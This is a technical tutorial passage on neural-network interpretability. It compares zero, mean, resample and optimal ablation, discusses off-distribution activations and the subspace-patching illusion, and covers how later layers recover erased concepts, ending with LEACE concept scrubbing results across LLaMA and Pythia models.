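The directions for a concept may partly overlap with the mean direction. If they do, zeroing them also removes some of the signal that keeps gates off, and the damage makes the model look as if it relies on the concept. A mean-preserving edit keeps that signal at its average level. Resampling also keeps the average but adds variation. That variation could do damage, since Tuomi found that random noise along the mean direction did 8 to 42 times as much damage as equally strong noise along a random direction.

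### Optimal ablation

The mean is the constant closest to the original values, but not necessarily the one that harms the model least. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways an ablation can cause damage. It deletes information about the input, and it can also "spoof" later layers by writing a value that makes the model treat the input as a different one, or as unlike anything in training. Only the damage from deletion measures how much the model needs the information.

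Optimal ablation tries to keep spoofing to a minimum. If $M_A(x, a)$ is the model's output on input $x$ when component $A$ has the value $a$, the optimal constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big),$$

where $L$ measures the distance from the clean run's output. Li and Janson start from the mean and find $a^*$ by gradient descent.

The constant that minimises expected loss does no more damage on average than any other replacement that is independent of the input. Zero and the mean are constants, so the minimisation already covers them. Resampling draws a different constant each time, so its expected loss is an average over constants, which can't be lower than the loss of the best one. All four methods remove the same information, so any extra damage from zero, the mean or resampling must come from the values they write.

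Li and Janson measured this extra damage in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, on indirect object identification. Given "Anna and Tom went out, and Anna handed the keys to", the model should answer "Tom". They ablated attention heads and MLP blocks one at a time. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. By this measure, the replacement value accounted for about two thirds of a typical component's apparent importance under mean ablation, and almost nine tenths under zero ablation.

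They also compared each method with counterfactual ablation, which uses the value from a matching prompt with different names and so changes little besides the information the task needs. Optimal ablation ranked the components most like counterfactual ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero.

The researcher fits the optimal constant to the task, so the constant can hide the effect of the erasure. If "door" were the right answer to every prompt, a constant that raised the score of "door" could mask the loss of whatever the model normally uses to find that answer. The researcher should therefore fit the constant on different prompts from those in the test, and the right answer should vary between prompts.

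Later work has not shown that optimal ablation is best for every purpose. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, used several kinds of ablation to search for circuits, small sets of components and connections meant to reproduce a model's behaviour on a task. For GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, the circuits' distance from the full model's behaviour was 0.30 with optimal constants, 0.29 with means and 0.03 with counterfactual values, where 0 is best. The comparison is biased towards counterfactual values because the benchmark also used them to score the circuits. *MIB* also fitted the optimal constants separately from the circuits to save computation, whereas Li and Janson fitted them together.

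### When the choice changes the conclusion

Zero and mean ablation gave similar results in several recent experiments that removed a small part of a model. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating five attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B reduced performance on school mathematics problems by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran their main experiments on five models with both zero and mean ablation. The accuracy drops from the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for attention heads and MLP blocks, and 0.80 or 0.86 for individual neurons, depending on how they selected the neurons.

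This agreement depends partly on the mean activations being close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two ablations on units that respond to grammar. The correlation was at least 0.988 in five models whose mean activations were almost zero, but 0.541 in GPT-2, where the means often differ from zero. A quick first check is therefore to compare the mean along the erased directions with the standard deviation. If the mean is much smaller, zero and mean ablation are nearly the same edit.

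The choice of replacement matters much more when a researcher keeps a small circuit and replaces everything else than when they replace only the circuit. Oskin tested both designs on the same components of a small GPT-2-style model. The first column of figures gives the share of predictions that changed when Oskin replaced the circuit, and the second gives the share that stayed the same when Oskin replaced the rest of the model.

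| Value written | Circuit replaced: prediction changed | Everything else replaced: prediction survived |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 81% | 33% |
| Mean | 74% | 5% |
| Resample | 75% | 3% |

Of the replacements, zero makes the circuit look best. Oskin's explanation is that most of what this model writes at a position lowers the score of the word it finally predicts. Setting everything outside the circuit to zero also removes those negative contributions, so the predicted word can score higher than in the clean run.

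The ranking of the methods can also depend on the measure. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested a well-known circuit of 26 attention heads for identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 small. The circuit recovered 96% of the model's average preference for the right name when activations outside it were replaced with means, 91% with optimal constants and 64% with resampled values. But it reproduced 41% of the model's wrong answers with resampled values, compared with 15% with means and 10% with optimal constants.

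### Choosing a value

The mean is the natural choice for the claim that a model uses the differences between nouns and verbs, since it removes those differences and keeps the usual level. Zero fits the broader claim that the model depends on something in this direction, including its constant part. An optimal constant suits a claim about how much the model depends on the information, because it gives the lowest estimate of the damage. Resampled or counterfactual values suit the claim that the model's answer follows the information it receives. In that case, the researcher should check that the answer moves towards the one that fits the new value.

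None of these constants is best in every model. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, replaced the activations of half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B. Next-word accuracy fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with each neuron's most common value, 49.7% with its mean, 48.0% with zero, and 27.0% or less with values from random or generated text. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, zero did better than the mean or the most common value when 90% of the neurons were replaced. The mean can also be a poor replacement for a neuron with two typical values, because it may fall between them, at a value the neuron seldom takes.

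A finding should therefore hold under at least two replacement values. Mean and resample work well together because their weaknesses differ. The mean can be a value that no real input produces, while a resampled value is realistic but often wrong for the sentence. If both edits do much more damage than their controls, neither weakness is likely to explain the whole result. The matched random control has to follow the same rule as the erasure, so if the erasure writes means, the control writes the means along its random directions. Otherwise, the comparison mixes the effect of the directions with the effect of the value.

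In *Beyond Importance* (2026), GPT-2 small's first MLP block was the most important component for recalling facts under both zero and mean ablation, but the size of the measured effects depended on which value replaced the activations. A claim such as "erasing part of speech lowers accuracy by 15 points" should therefore include the value that the hook wrote. If writing zero does great damage and writing the mean does almost none, the experiment shows that the model relies on a constant, and gives little reason to think that it uses the concept.

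## Edits that put the model in states it never reaches by itself

A hook can write an ordinary value along the erased directions and still create a vector that no text would produce. Suppose nouns always have a component near 2 along some direction, and verbs a component near −2. A mean-preserving edit gives every word a component of about 0, a value the later layers never received in training. An off-distribution state is an edited activation unlike those the model reaches on natural inputs. The fourth condition for a sound erasure experiment is that the later layers process the edited vector as they process natural ones, which training doesn't guarantee for off-distribution states.

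### How an edit leaves the natural set

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show with a simple case that natural ingredients can add up to an unnatural whole. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ both lie on its edge. A hook that combines the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other can produce $(r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is

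$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41\,r.$$

The new point is outside the disc, although each of its coordinates has a naturally occurring value. Grant and colleagues prove that axis-aligned boxes are the only convex sets without this problem, because a box contains every combination of its coordinates' values. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) uses a similar idea as a safeguard by searching for subspaces that share as little information as possible, so that a researcher can recombine their contents fairly freely.

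Erasure has the same problem when the erased coordinate correlates with the others. In the earlier example with two coordinates and a correlation of 0.8, orthogonal erasure changes $(1, 1)$ to $(0, 1)$, and LEACE changes it to $(0.8, 1)$. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the mean after allowing for variances and correlations. It rises from 1.05 to 1.67 with orthogonal erasure and falls to 1.00 with LEACE. LEACE can never increase it, because LEACE is an orthogonal projection in the whitened space, where the Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary distance from the mean.

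A vector can have a small Mahalanobis distance and still be one the model never produces by itself. If the nouns cluster at 2 and the verbs at −2, the point with the smallest distance is midway between them, where there are no activations. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the models that score answers during training, flags patched activations whose Mahalanobis distance exceeds 2. Such a check would flag a vector after LEACE only if it had flagged the vector before the edit.

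Grant and colleagues also tested three common interventions in language models. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two class means to an activation. A sparse autoencoder replaces an activation with a reconstruction built from learned features. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a subspace whose contents, copied from one input into another, change the model's answer in a chosen way. They used the earth mover's distance (roughly, how far one cloud of points has to move to become the other) to compare each method's edited vectors with the natural vectors they were supposed to imitate. For all three methods, the edited vectors diverged by more than the natural baseline. Grant and colleagues point out that this divergence alone does not make the methods invalid.

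Some interventions can aim for an activation that occurs naturally, such as that of another noun. Erasing part of speech has no such target, because every English word in a sentence has a part of speech. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) keeps edited activations on the curved surface that natural ones occupy, instead of moving them in a straight line. This works for steering from one value of a concept to another, but the surface may contain no point for a word without a part of speech.

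### Harmless divergence and hidden pathways

Some divergence does not change the output. If the next step multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the edit adds a vector $d$ with $Wd = 0$, then $W(h + d) = Wh$. The edited vector may be very unusual, but everything computed from $Wh$ stays the same. Grant and colleagues extend this to all the later layers together. They call the set of edits that never change those layers' output the behavioural null-space.

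Other divergence triggers a hidden pathway, a computation that natural inputs never trigger but an edited activation can. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with three hidden units that answers "A" when the units' total output is positive. One unit computes

$$\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

The natural activations are $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$ for class A, and $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$ for class B. One of the three units outputs zero on all four, and the other two detect class A. Adding the difference between the class means, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, to the first class B activation gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. On this patched activation, the previously inactive unit outputs 0.5, the other two output zero, and the network predicts class A. The patch therefore produces the expected answer through a unit that plays no part in detecting class A on natural activations.

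Erasure can activate the same unit. The third coordinate is 1 in every natural activation, so it carries no information about the class, but it helps keep the unit off. Setting it to zero turns $(1,0,1,0)$ into $(1,0,0,0)$, the unit outputs 1, and the score for "A" rises from 0.25 to 1.25. Setting it to its mean changes nothing, because the mean is also 1. Tuomi's experiment on Phi-2 may be a partial example in a real model. Erasing the stream's mean direction opened far more gates than usual. Those gates also open on some natural inputs, so only the number open at once was unusual.

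An off-distribution state can also look harmless on one set of prompts and cause trouble on another. Grant and colleagues add a context signal and a third answer, "C", to their network. After the patch, the network still answers "A" when the signal is below 0.75, but it answers "C" when the signal is between 0.75 and 1, even though natural inputs in that range would not produce "C". Testing an erasure on a single sentence template could miss the same kind of dependence on context.

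Whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim. If adding a certain vector makes the network answer "A", the patch is good evidence that the vector can have this effect, whichever unit responds, but not that the network normally recognises class A that way. An edit in the behavioural null-space can't mislead anyone about the final output, but it may change the intermediate layers and mislead someone who studies those.

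In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), projecting a random direction out of all 80 layers of a model changed the text of 42 of 50 completions in one test and 44 of 50 in another, but preserved the behaviour under study. The changes in the text were therefore harmless for a claim about that behaviour, but not for a claim about the exact wording.

### The subspace-patching illusion

The best-known dispute about hidden pathways concerns patching along a single direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, examined an edit that replaces the component of an activation $h$ along a unit vector $v$ with the component from another input's activation $\tilde h$:

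$$h' = h + (\tilde h \cdot v - h \cdot v)\,v.$$

Patching along $v$ changes the output as intended only if the two inputs have different components along $v$ and moving along $v$ affects the output. Makelov and colleagues noticed that $v$ can get these two properties from unrelated directions. The component along a disconnected direction differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output, while the component along a dormant direction can affect the output but is the same on every natural input. Patching along either direction alone leaves the output unchanged. Patching along their sum uses the difference in the disconnected component to give the dormant component a value it never has on natural inputs.

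Their toy network takes a number $x$, computes the hidden activation $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs $0h_1 + 2h_2 + 1h_3$, which equals $x$. The first coordinate is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries $x$ to the output. Suppose a researcher patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1.

| Patch | Hidden activation | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Along the third coordinate | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
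| Along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the output is the same as for an input of 5, even though the coordinate that normally carries the signal is still 1. The whole effect comes from $h_2$, which is zero on every natural input.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the task of picking the right one of two names. They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the two names, once in an MLP's hidden activations and once in the residual stream. The figures are the percentages by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100%, the preference is gone, and above 100% the model prefers the wrong name on average.

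| What they patched | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later computation reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP activation slightly helped the model instead of misleading it. The MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space are disconnected. The residual stream has no direction that is disconnected from all later components, so Makelov and colleagues made the comparison there using the directions read by the three attention heads that matter most for the task. They recommend searching in the residual stream, where the illusion is less likely, and testing how a direction works as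 well as its effect on the output.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They mainly object that the correct direction would also count as an illusion under the same test. In the toy network, moving along $(0, -1, 2)$ leaves the output unchanged, so even the correct direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, has a disconnected part. Removing that part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching along this remainder from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, an 80% loss of effect.

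Wu and colleagues also doubt that the examples from real models show much. Patching the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model gets 91.6% of the prompts right, and they regard this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that accounting for half of the model's preference is a lot for one component when several contribute. In their second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction can fit just that pair and is unlikely to work for other facts.

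The reply shows that the loss of effect is a poor test by itself, but not that the patch followed the model's usual route. One of Makelov and colleagues' controls suggests that the patch didn't. They replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and could still find an effective direction, so the direction's existence is weak evidence of what the MLP had learned.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that checking for dormant directions isn't enough. It considers a model with one direction that separates "man" from "woman" and another that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Both directions are active on natural text, yet a linear map can join them so that swapping the subject's gender appears to change "is" to "are", a rule that English doesn't have. Using DAS, Sutter and colleagues found such spurious links in models performing grammatical agreement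 and two-digit addition.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, attribute much of the problem to how DAS is trained. They compare patching each learned subspace with patching the whole activation at the same place, which requires no training. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder has an opposite effect. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the effect grows, and DAS trained with it exceeded the whole-activation patch at most places inside the networks they tested. Training DAS to match the effect the network itself produces, with nothing else changed, removed most of the excess. In Makelov and colleagues' results, even the residual-stream direction that they consider faithful had a larger effect than the whole activation, 140.7% against 123.6%.

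### A benchmark with planted pathways

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions worked for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026) addressed this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four pretrained models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B). They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, mostly on two tasks: choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, and choosing "he" or "she" for a noun such as "king".

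A planted unit reads the normalised input $x$ of an MLP a few layers after the edit and computes

$$a = \max(0,\; u \cdot x - b),$$

where $u$ is a chosen direction and $b$ is slightly larger than the highest value of $u \cdot x$ on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all those prompts, and the model behaves as before. An edit that pushes $u \cdot x$ beyond $b$ switches it on, and it then pushes the model towards some answer. Each configuration has 24 such units.

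Liu and Chen varied where the units send their signal. Some write straight to the output as new neurons, some drive one existing neuron, and some spread the signal over 64 existing neurons. In all these cases, individual neurons leave their natural range, so a test that examines neurons one at a time can detect the pathway. The version hardest to detect spreads the signal over 128 neurons and clips each to its natural range, so that only their combination is unusual.

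Turning the pathways off shows which interventions relied on them. Liu and Chen call an intervention a wrong-mechanism success if it produces the intended answer only while the pathways are on. They tested whether detectors could tell these from genuine successes. They scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Random guessing would give 0.5. The ranges below cover all four models and both tasks.

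| Detector | Visible pathways | Every neuron in range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Clamping later neurons | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Projecting onto nearby natural activations, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

On the gender task, the nearest-neighbour distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46, below chance for every model and every kind of pathway, because wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen think this is probably because a planted pathway lets a small edit change the answer, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. A small distance from natural activations therefore doesn't guarantee that an intervention worked through the model's own mechanism.

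The clamping test measures an edit's effects on later layers. For each later MLP neuron, Liu and Chen record the range of values on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeat the edited run, holding every neuron inside its range, layer by layer, and measure how much of the model's preference for its answer disappears. If most of that preference disappears, the answer depended on activity that doesn't occur in natural runs. Harmless divergence scores zero because it doesn't affect later neurons.

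This works well for visible pathways, but Liu and Chen designed those to be visible to this kind of test. When every neuron stayed in range, clamping scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. First projecting each layer's activations onto nearby natural ones raised the scores to 0.73 to 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's agreement task. On the gender task, the scores with projection were only 0.48 for Qwen and 0.57 for GPT-2, so all the detectors in the benchmark can still miss such pathways.

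The benchmark also confirms that a search tends to find shortcuts. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the gender task in models with visible pathways, 81% to 100% of its successful edits worked mostly through the planted units. In GPT-2, a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers cut this share to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%.

Liu and Chen then applied the clamping test to unmodified models, counting a success as suspicious if clamping removed more than the model's typical preference on natural prompts. With standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none were in Qwen2.5-7B. They also ran restricted searches that barred DAS from the direction it had found before and from one or more of the main directions of variation. In Pythia-6.9B with one main direction excluded, none of 2,232 successes was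 suspicious. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successes on the agreement task were suspicious, as were 10 of 71 on the gender task. These suspicious successes are only candidates, because unmodified models have no planted pathway to confirm them and later layers may react to the clamping itself.

The low rates for standard interventions are evidence only against pathways that push single MLP neurons out of range. In models with planted pathways, the same criterion caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the pathway pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed in range. The test also clamps only MLP neurons at the last token, so it misses pathways that run through attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that learned directions had significant effects in unmodified models even where patching the whole activation had none, and most of those effects depended on changes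 in attention.

### What carries over to erasure

All of Liu and Chen's interventions were meant to produce a particular answer, and none was an erasure. DAS was trained to find directions that produced that answer. Researchers fit mean projection and LEACE to activations and labels without running the later layers, so the fitting doesn't favour a direction for triggering a pathway that gives a convenient answer.

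Mean projection and LEACE have another protection against Makelov and colleagues' illusion, because both change an activation only along differences between class means. A dormant direction has the same value on every natural input, so the class means don't differ along it and neither method changes the activation in that direction. Directions taken from a probe lack this protection. In the toy network, $h_2$ is always zero, so a probe's weight on it doesn't affect the probe's predictions and can take any value unless the researcher penalises large weights. The table shows what erasing different directions does when the input is 1.

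| Erased direction | Hidden activation | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $(1, 0, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the difference between class means | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| $(1, 0, 0)$, a probe with no weight on $h_2$ | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, a probe with a positive weight on $h_2$ | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | 0 |
| $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, a probe with a negative weight on $h_2$ | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 2 |

All three probes read the input perfectly from $h_1$, which the network ignores. Erasing the probe's direction leaves the output unchanged, eliminates it or doubles it, depending on an arbitrary weight. Real activations are rarely exactly constant along a direction, but Emneby and colleagues found that probes can put large weights on directions with little variance, so a milder version of this is plausible. INLP also takes its directions from probes, so it has the same weakness.

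Erasing a direction can still put the model in a state it never reaches by itself if the researcher chooses the direction for its effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues used $h' = h - (h \cdot v)v$, without requiring $v$ to have length one, to imitate a method that edits facts in GPT-2 XL. In a range of middle layers, this apparent erasure with a suitable $v$ made the model state a chosen falsehood about as successfully as the original method did. The effect almost vanished when they removed the disconnected part of $v$.

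General disruption is a more common danger for erasure than a hidden pathway that gives the right answer. Almost any malfunction lowers accuracy, whereas a misleading success in patching requires one specific answer. Matched random controls catch some of this disruption, but they can't rule out a malfunction that occurs only along the concept's own directions. A hidden pathway is less likely to explain a near-zero change in accuracy, because it would have to supply the right answer on many prompts without the erased information.

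The clamping test could help explain large drops in accuracy, but the ranges should come from natural text of all classes together. Liu and Chen clamp neurons to the ranges for one answer. After an erasure, ranges taken only from nouns could put back the information the edit removed. If accuracy stays low with every later neuron in its range, neurons leaving their ranges can't explain the drop, though unusual combinations and changes in attention still might. If accuracy recovers, out-of-range activity probably contributed to the drop, unless the clamping made later layers compensate. The researcher should also clamp the clean run and check that its output barely changes.

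## Erased information that later layers recover

If a hook erases a concept only at layer `L`, a later layer may add it back to the activations, which is called recovery. If this happens before the model uses the concept, the output barely changes, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it.

An erasure can have a small effect for two other reasons. First, the edit may miss a redundant copy of the information in the same activation, as in Jiang's toy vector $(y, y)$, where it deletes only one coordinate. Second, later components may change their outputs in a way that offsets the ablation's effect on the model's answer. This is called self-repair, and it can happen without the concept returning. Training new probes on activations from the intervened run helps to tell these cases apart.

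| What happened | New probe at layer `L` | New probe at a later layer | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The edit missed a redundant copy | Succeeds | Usually succeeds | May survive |
| A later layer recovered the concept | Fails | Succeeds | May survive |
| Self-repair without recovery | Fails | Fails | Survives, at least in part |

A concept can also return too late to help. If layer 6 uses part of speech but the model doesn't recover it until layer 9, a probe at layer 9 succeeds, but the model's answer may still be wrong.

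### How a concept can return

If the hook edits every position in a standard transformer, a concept can return only if a later layer can compute it from information in the edited vectors. Linear erasure leaves several ways for this to happen.

A later layer can pick up nonlinear traces in the same vector. In the earlier example, LEACE leaves nouns at 2 and −2 and verbs at 1 and −1. An MLP can write the absolute value along a new direction, and a linear probe at layer `L+1` can then distinguish the classes again. *LEACE* mentions earlier nonlinear erasers based on kernels, functions that determine which nonlinear classifiers the eraser guards against. These erasers don't generalise well from one kernel to another, so they may still leave traces that an MLP can use.

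Later layers can also recover an erased concept from features that correlate with it. After a linear erasure of part of speech, the vector for "door" still identifies the word, which is almost always a noun. No single linear feature correlates with the tag any more, but an MLP unit that responds only to "door" can add a noun signal to the stream. Preventing this would require erasing the word's identity too. After erasing a concept, Elazar and colleagues sometimes found higher probe accuracy in later layers. They treat this as a reason for caution, because INLP removes only linear information and its classifiers can rely on features that merely correlate with the label.

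Attention can also bring the concept back from positions that the hook didn't edit. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues traced this in BERT in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022). In sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", they masked the verb and tested whether BERT preferred "goes" to "go". They then used INLP to erase grammatical number at a single position, either the subject noun or the masked verb.

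Erasing number at the verb lowered accuracy only after layer 9. Before that, attention could bring the information from elsewhere in the sentence. Erasing it at the noun lowered accuracy only up to layer 8, by which point the information had reached other positions. When Lasri and colleagues blocked the verb's attention to the noun, accuracy fell by about 10 points at most. When they blocked every word's attention to the noun, it fell by up to about 40. Much of the number information therefore reached the verb through other words, so an edit to the noun alone can miss information that has already spread.

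Editing every position blocks this route only if the eraser works at each one. BERT encodes number differently for nouns and verbs, and an eraser fitted to one had almost no effect on the other. An eraser fitted to a mixture of both worked on the noun but did little on the masked verb. Elazar and colleagues did not edit BERT's special tokens, such as the end-of-sentence marker, because they had not fitted INLP on them. Attention could in principle retrieve part of speech from those tokens.

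The model can also recompute the concept from context. Even if an eraser perfectly removed each word's part of speech from that word's own vector, later layers could still infer it from the neighbouring words. After "the nurse opened the", for example, the next word is probably a noun or an adjective.

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, tested how well context can replace missing information. They damaged the inputs of five language models and of small attention-only transformers that they trained on undamaged number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and the models often still gave the right answer. To locate the relevant information, they copied activations from the clean run into the damaged one. In a ten-layer model, copying at a damaged position in layer 0 affected the right answer's score about 20 times as much as copying at an intact position. By layers 3 and 4,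 copying at intact positions had the larger effect. Garg and Beck treat recovery from damaged inputs as a separate problem from self-repair after an internal ablation, and their results don't show that a model rebuilds a concept in the same way after a hook erases it.

| What a later layer uses | Does editing every position at layer `L` prevent it? |
| --- | --- |
| Nonlinear traces of the concept | No |
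| Correlated features, such as the word's identity | No |
| A copy at another position | Yes, if the eraser works at every position |
| The surrounding words, from which it infers the concept | No |

### Erasing at one layer and probing at another

To test for recovery directly, Elazar and colleagues erased a concept from layer $i$ of BERT with INLP, ran the remaining layers, and trained a new probe on each later layer $j$. They compared its accuracy with that of an ordinary probe at layer $j$ in the clean run. The test covered coarse part of speech, named entities and the two kinds of phrase boundary, which INLP can erase without removing too many dimensions.

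When BERT could see the word, later layers largely recovered part-of-speech information erased in any of the first seven layers. Probes on those later layers scored only 5.72 to 12.69 points below their accuracy without erasure, which was above 80% at every layer. Always guessing the most common tag would have given 31.8%. Erasure in the second half of the network left larger losses, from 16.57 to 46.39 points.

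Recovery by later layers could explain why erasing part of speech from a single layer of BERT with LEACE had only a mild effect up to layer 8. The model may use part of speech in those early layers, or restore it for later ones. The single-layer experiment can't distinguish these possibilities from the model not needing part of speech at all.

A late edit has an advantage because the model has fewer layers left in which to rebuild the concept. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) tested 17 concepts, such as negation and sentiment, across 29 models. Henry erased each concept either at the layers where its classes were furthest apart or slightly later, then measured how far apart the classes still were at the final layer. The later edit left less separation in 341 of 493 combinations of model and concept. But it did better than edits at other layers of similar depth in only 263, which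 is no better than chance. Depth therefore accounts for most of the advantage. For the same reason, a layer-by-layer erasure profile can peak late even if the model uses the concept throughout.

Depth can't explain the results for masked words, where the pattern for part of speech was reversed and erasure was harder to recover from in the lower layers than in the upper ones. After Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from layer 2, probes on all later layers reached only 32.7% to 42.1%, barely above the constant guess.

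One possible reason is that a masked word's vector doesn't contain the word's identity, so the later layers have to infer part of speech from context, and an early edit may disrupt that inference. INLP may also have done more general damage in the masked setting. Elazar and colleagues warn against comparing the two settings because they didn't control for differences such as the number of dimensions removed, and they leave the recovery patterns for further research to explain. Repeating the test with random directions would show how much probe accuracy falls from damage alone.

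After each erasure, Lasri and colleagues measured how much number information was missing at the verb's position in later layers and how often BERT chose the right verb form. The two matched closely, with accuracy holding up where number information returned and falling where the loss persisted. The link is unusually clear in this task because choosing correctly between "goes" and "go" requires the subject's number. In ordinary word prediction, part of speech is only one of many clues, so changes in accuracy need not match the recovery of that information.

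### Concept scrubbing

The most direct remedy is to erase the concept again at every layer, which Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing. They argue that INLP is unsuitable because deleting dozens of dimensions at each layer reduces the output to gibberish. LEACE removes few enough dimensions to make scrubbing practical.

1. Collect the activations $H_1$ that enter the first layer for a large sample of labelled text.
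2. Fit a LEACE eraser to the current activations and their labels, and store it.
3. Apply the eraser to the activations at once: $H_\ell \leftarrow P_\ell(H_\ell - \mu_\ell) + \mu_\ell$.
4. Run the layer on the edited activations to get $H_{\ell+1}$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the last layer.

At test time, hooks apply all the stored erasers in a single pass.

The order matters because every edit changes the activations that later layers produce. Suppose the difference between the noun and verb means is $(2, 0)$ at one layer, and the next layer adds $(0, 2)$ to it by inferring part of speech from context. In the clean run, the difference after that layer is $(2, 2)$, so an orthogonal eraser fitted to clean activations removes the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. But in the intervened run, the first edit has already removed $(2, 0)$, and the difference is $(0, 2)$. The clean eraser turns this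 into

$$(0, 2) - (1, 1) = (-1, 1),$$

so the classes still differ and a linear probe can separate them. An eraser fitted to the edited activations removes $(0, 1)$ and leaves no difference.

Fitting erasers in sequence takes a lot of storage or computation. Belrose and colleagues fitted theirs on about 4.2 million tokens, which an automatic tagger had labelled with parts of speech. Storing the activations between steps took up to 500 GB. Recomputing them from the start for each layer avoids this storage, but makes the computation grow with the square of the number of layers.

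They tested scrubbing on seven language models from two families, LLaMA and Pythia. They measured loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. As a control, they projected out random subspaces of the same rank at every layer. They also tried an older linear eraser, SAL (Spectral Attribute Removal), which doesn't adjust for correlations between features. The last column gives the loss of a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

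| Model | Clean | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
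| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues interpret the results as strong evidence that these models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. In LLaMA 7B, scrubbing with LEACE removed almost half of the model's advantage over the frequency baseline (1.04 of 2.21 bits), while random erasure removed none of it. But the random erasure, like the BERT controls, matched only the number of dimensions erased, not their variance.

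### Damage beyond the concept

Three of the four Pythia models did worse than the frequency baseline, with Pythia 6.9B the furthest above it (3.57 against 2.66). Missing information alone can't explain that. These models must have given too much probability to the wrong tokens, so the later layers must have responded badly to the edited vectors.

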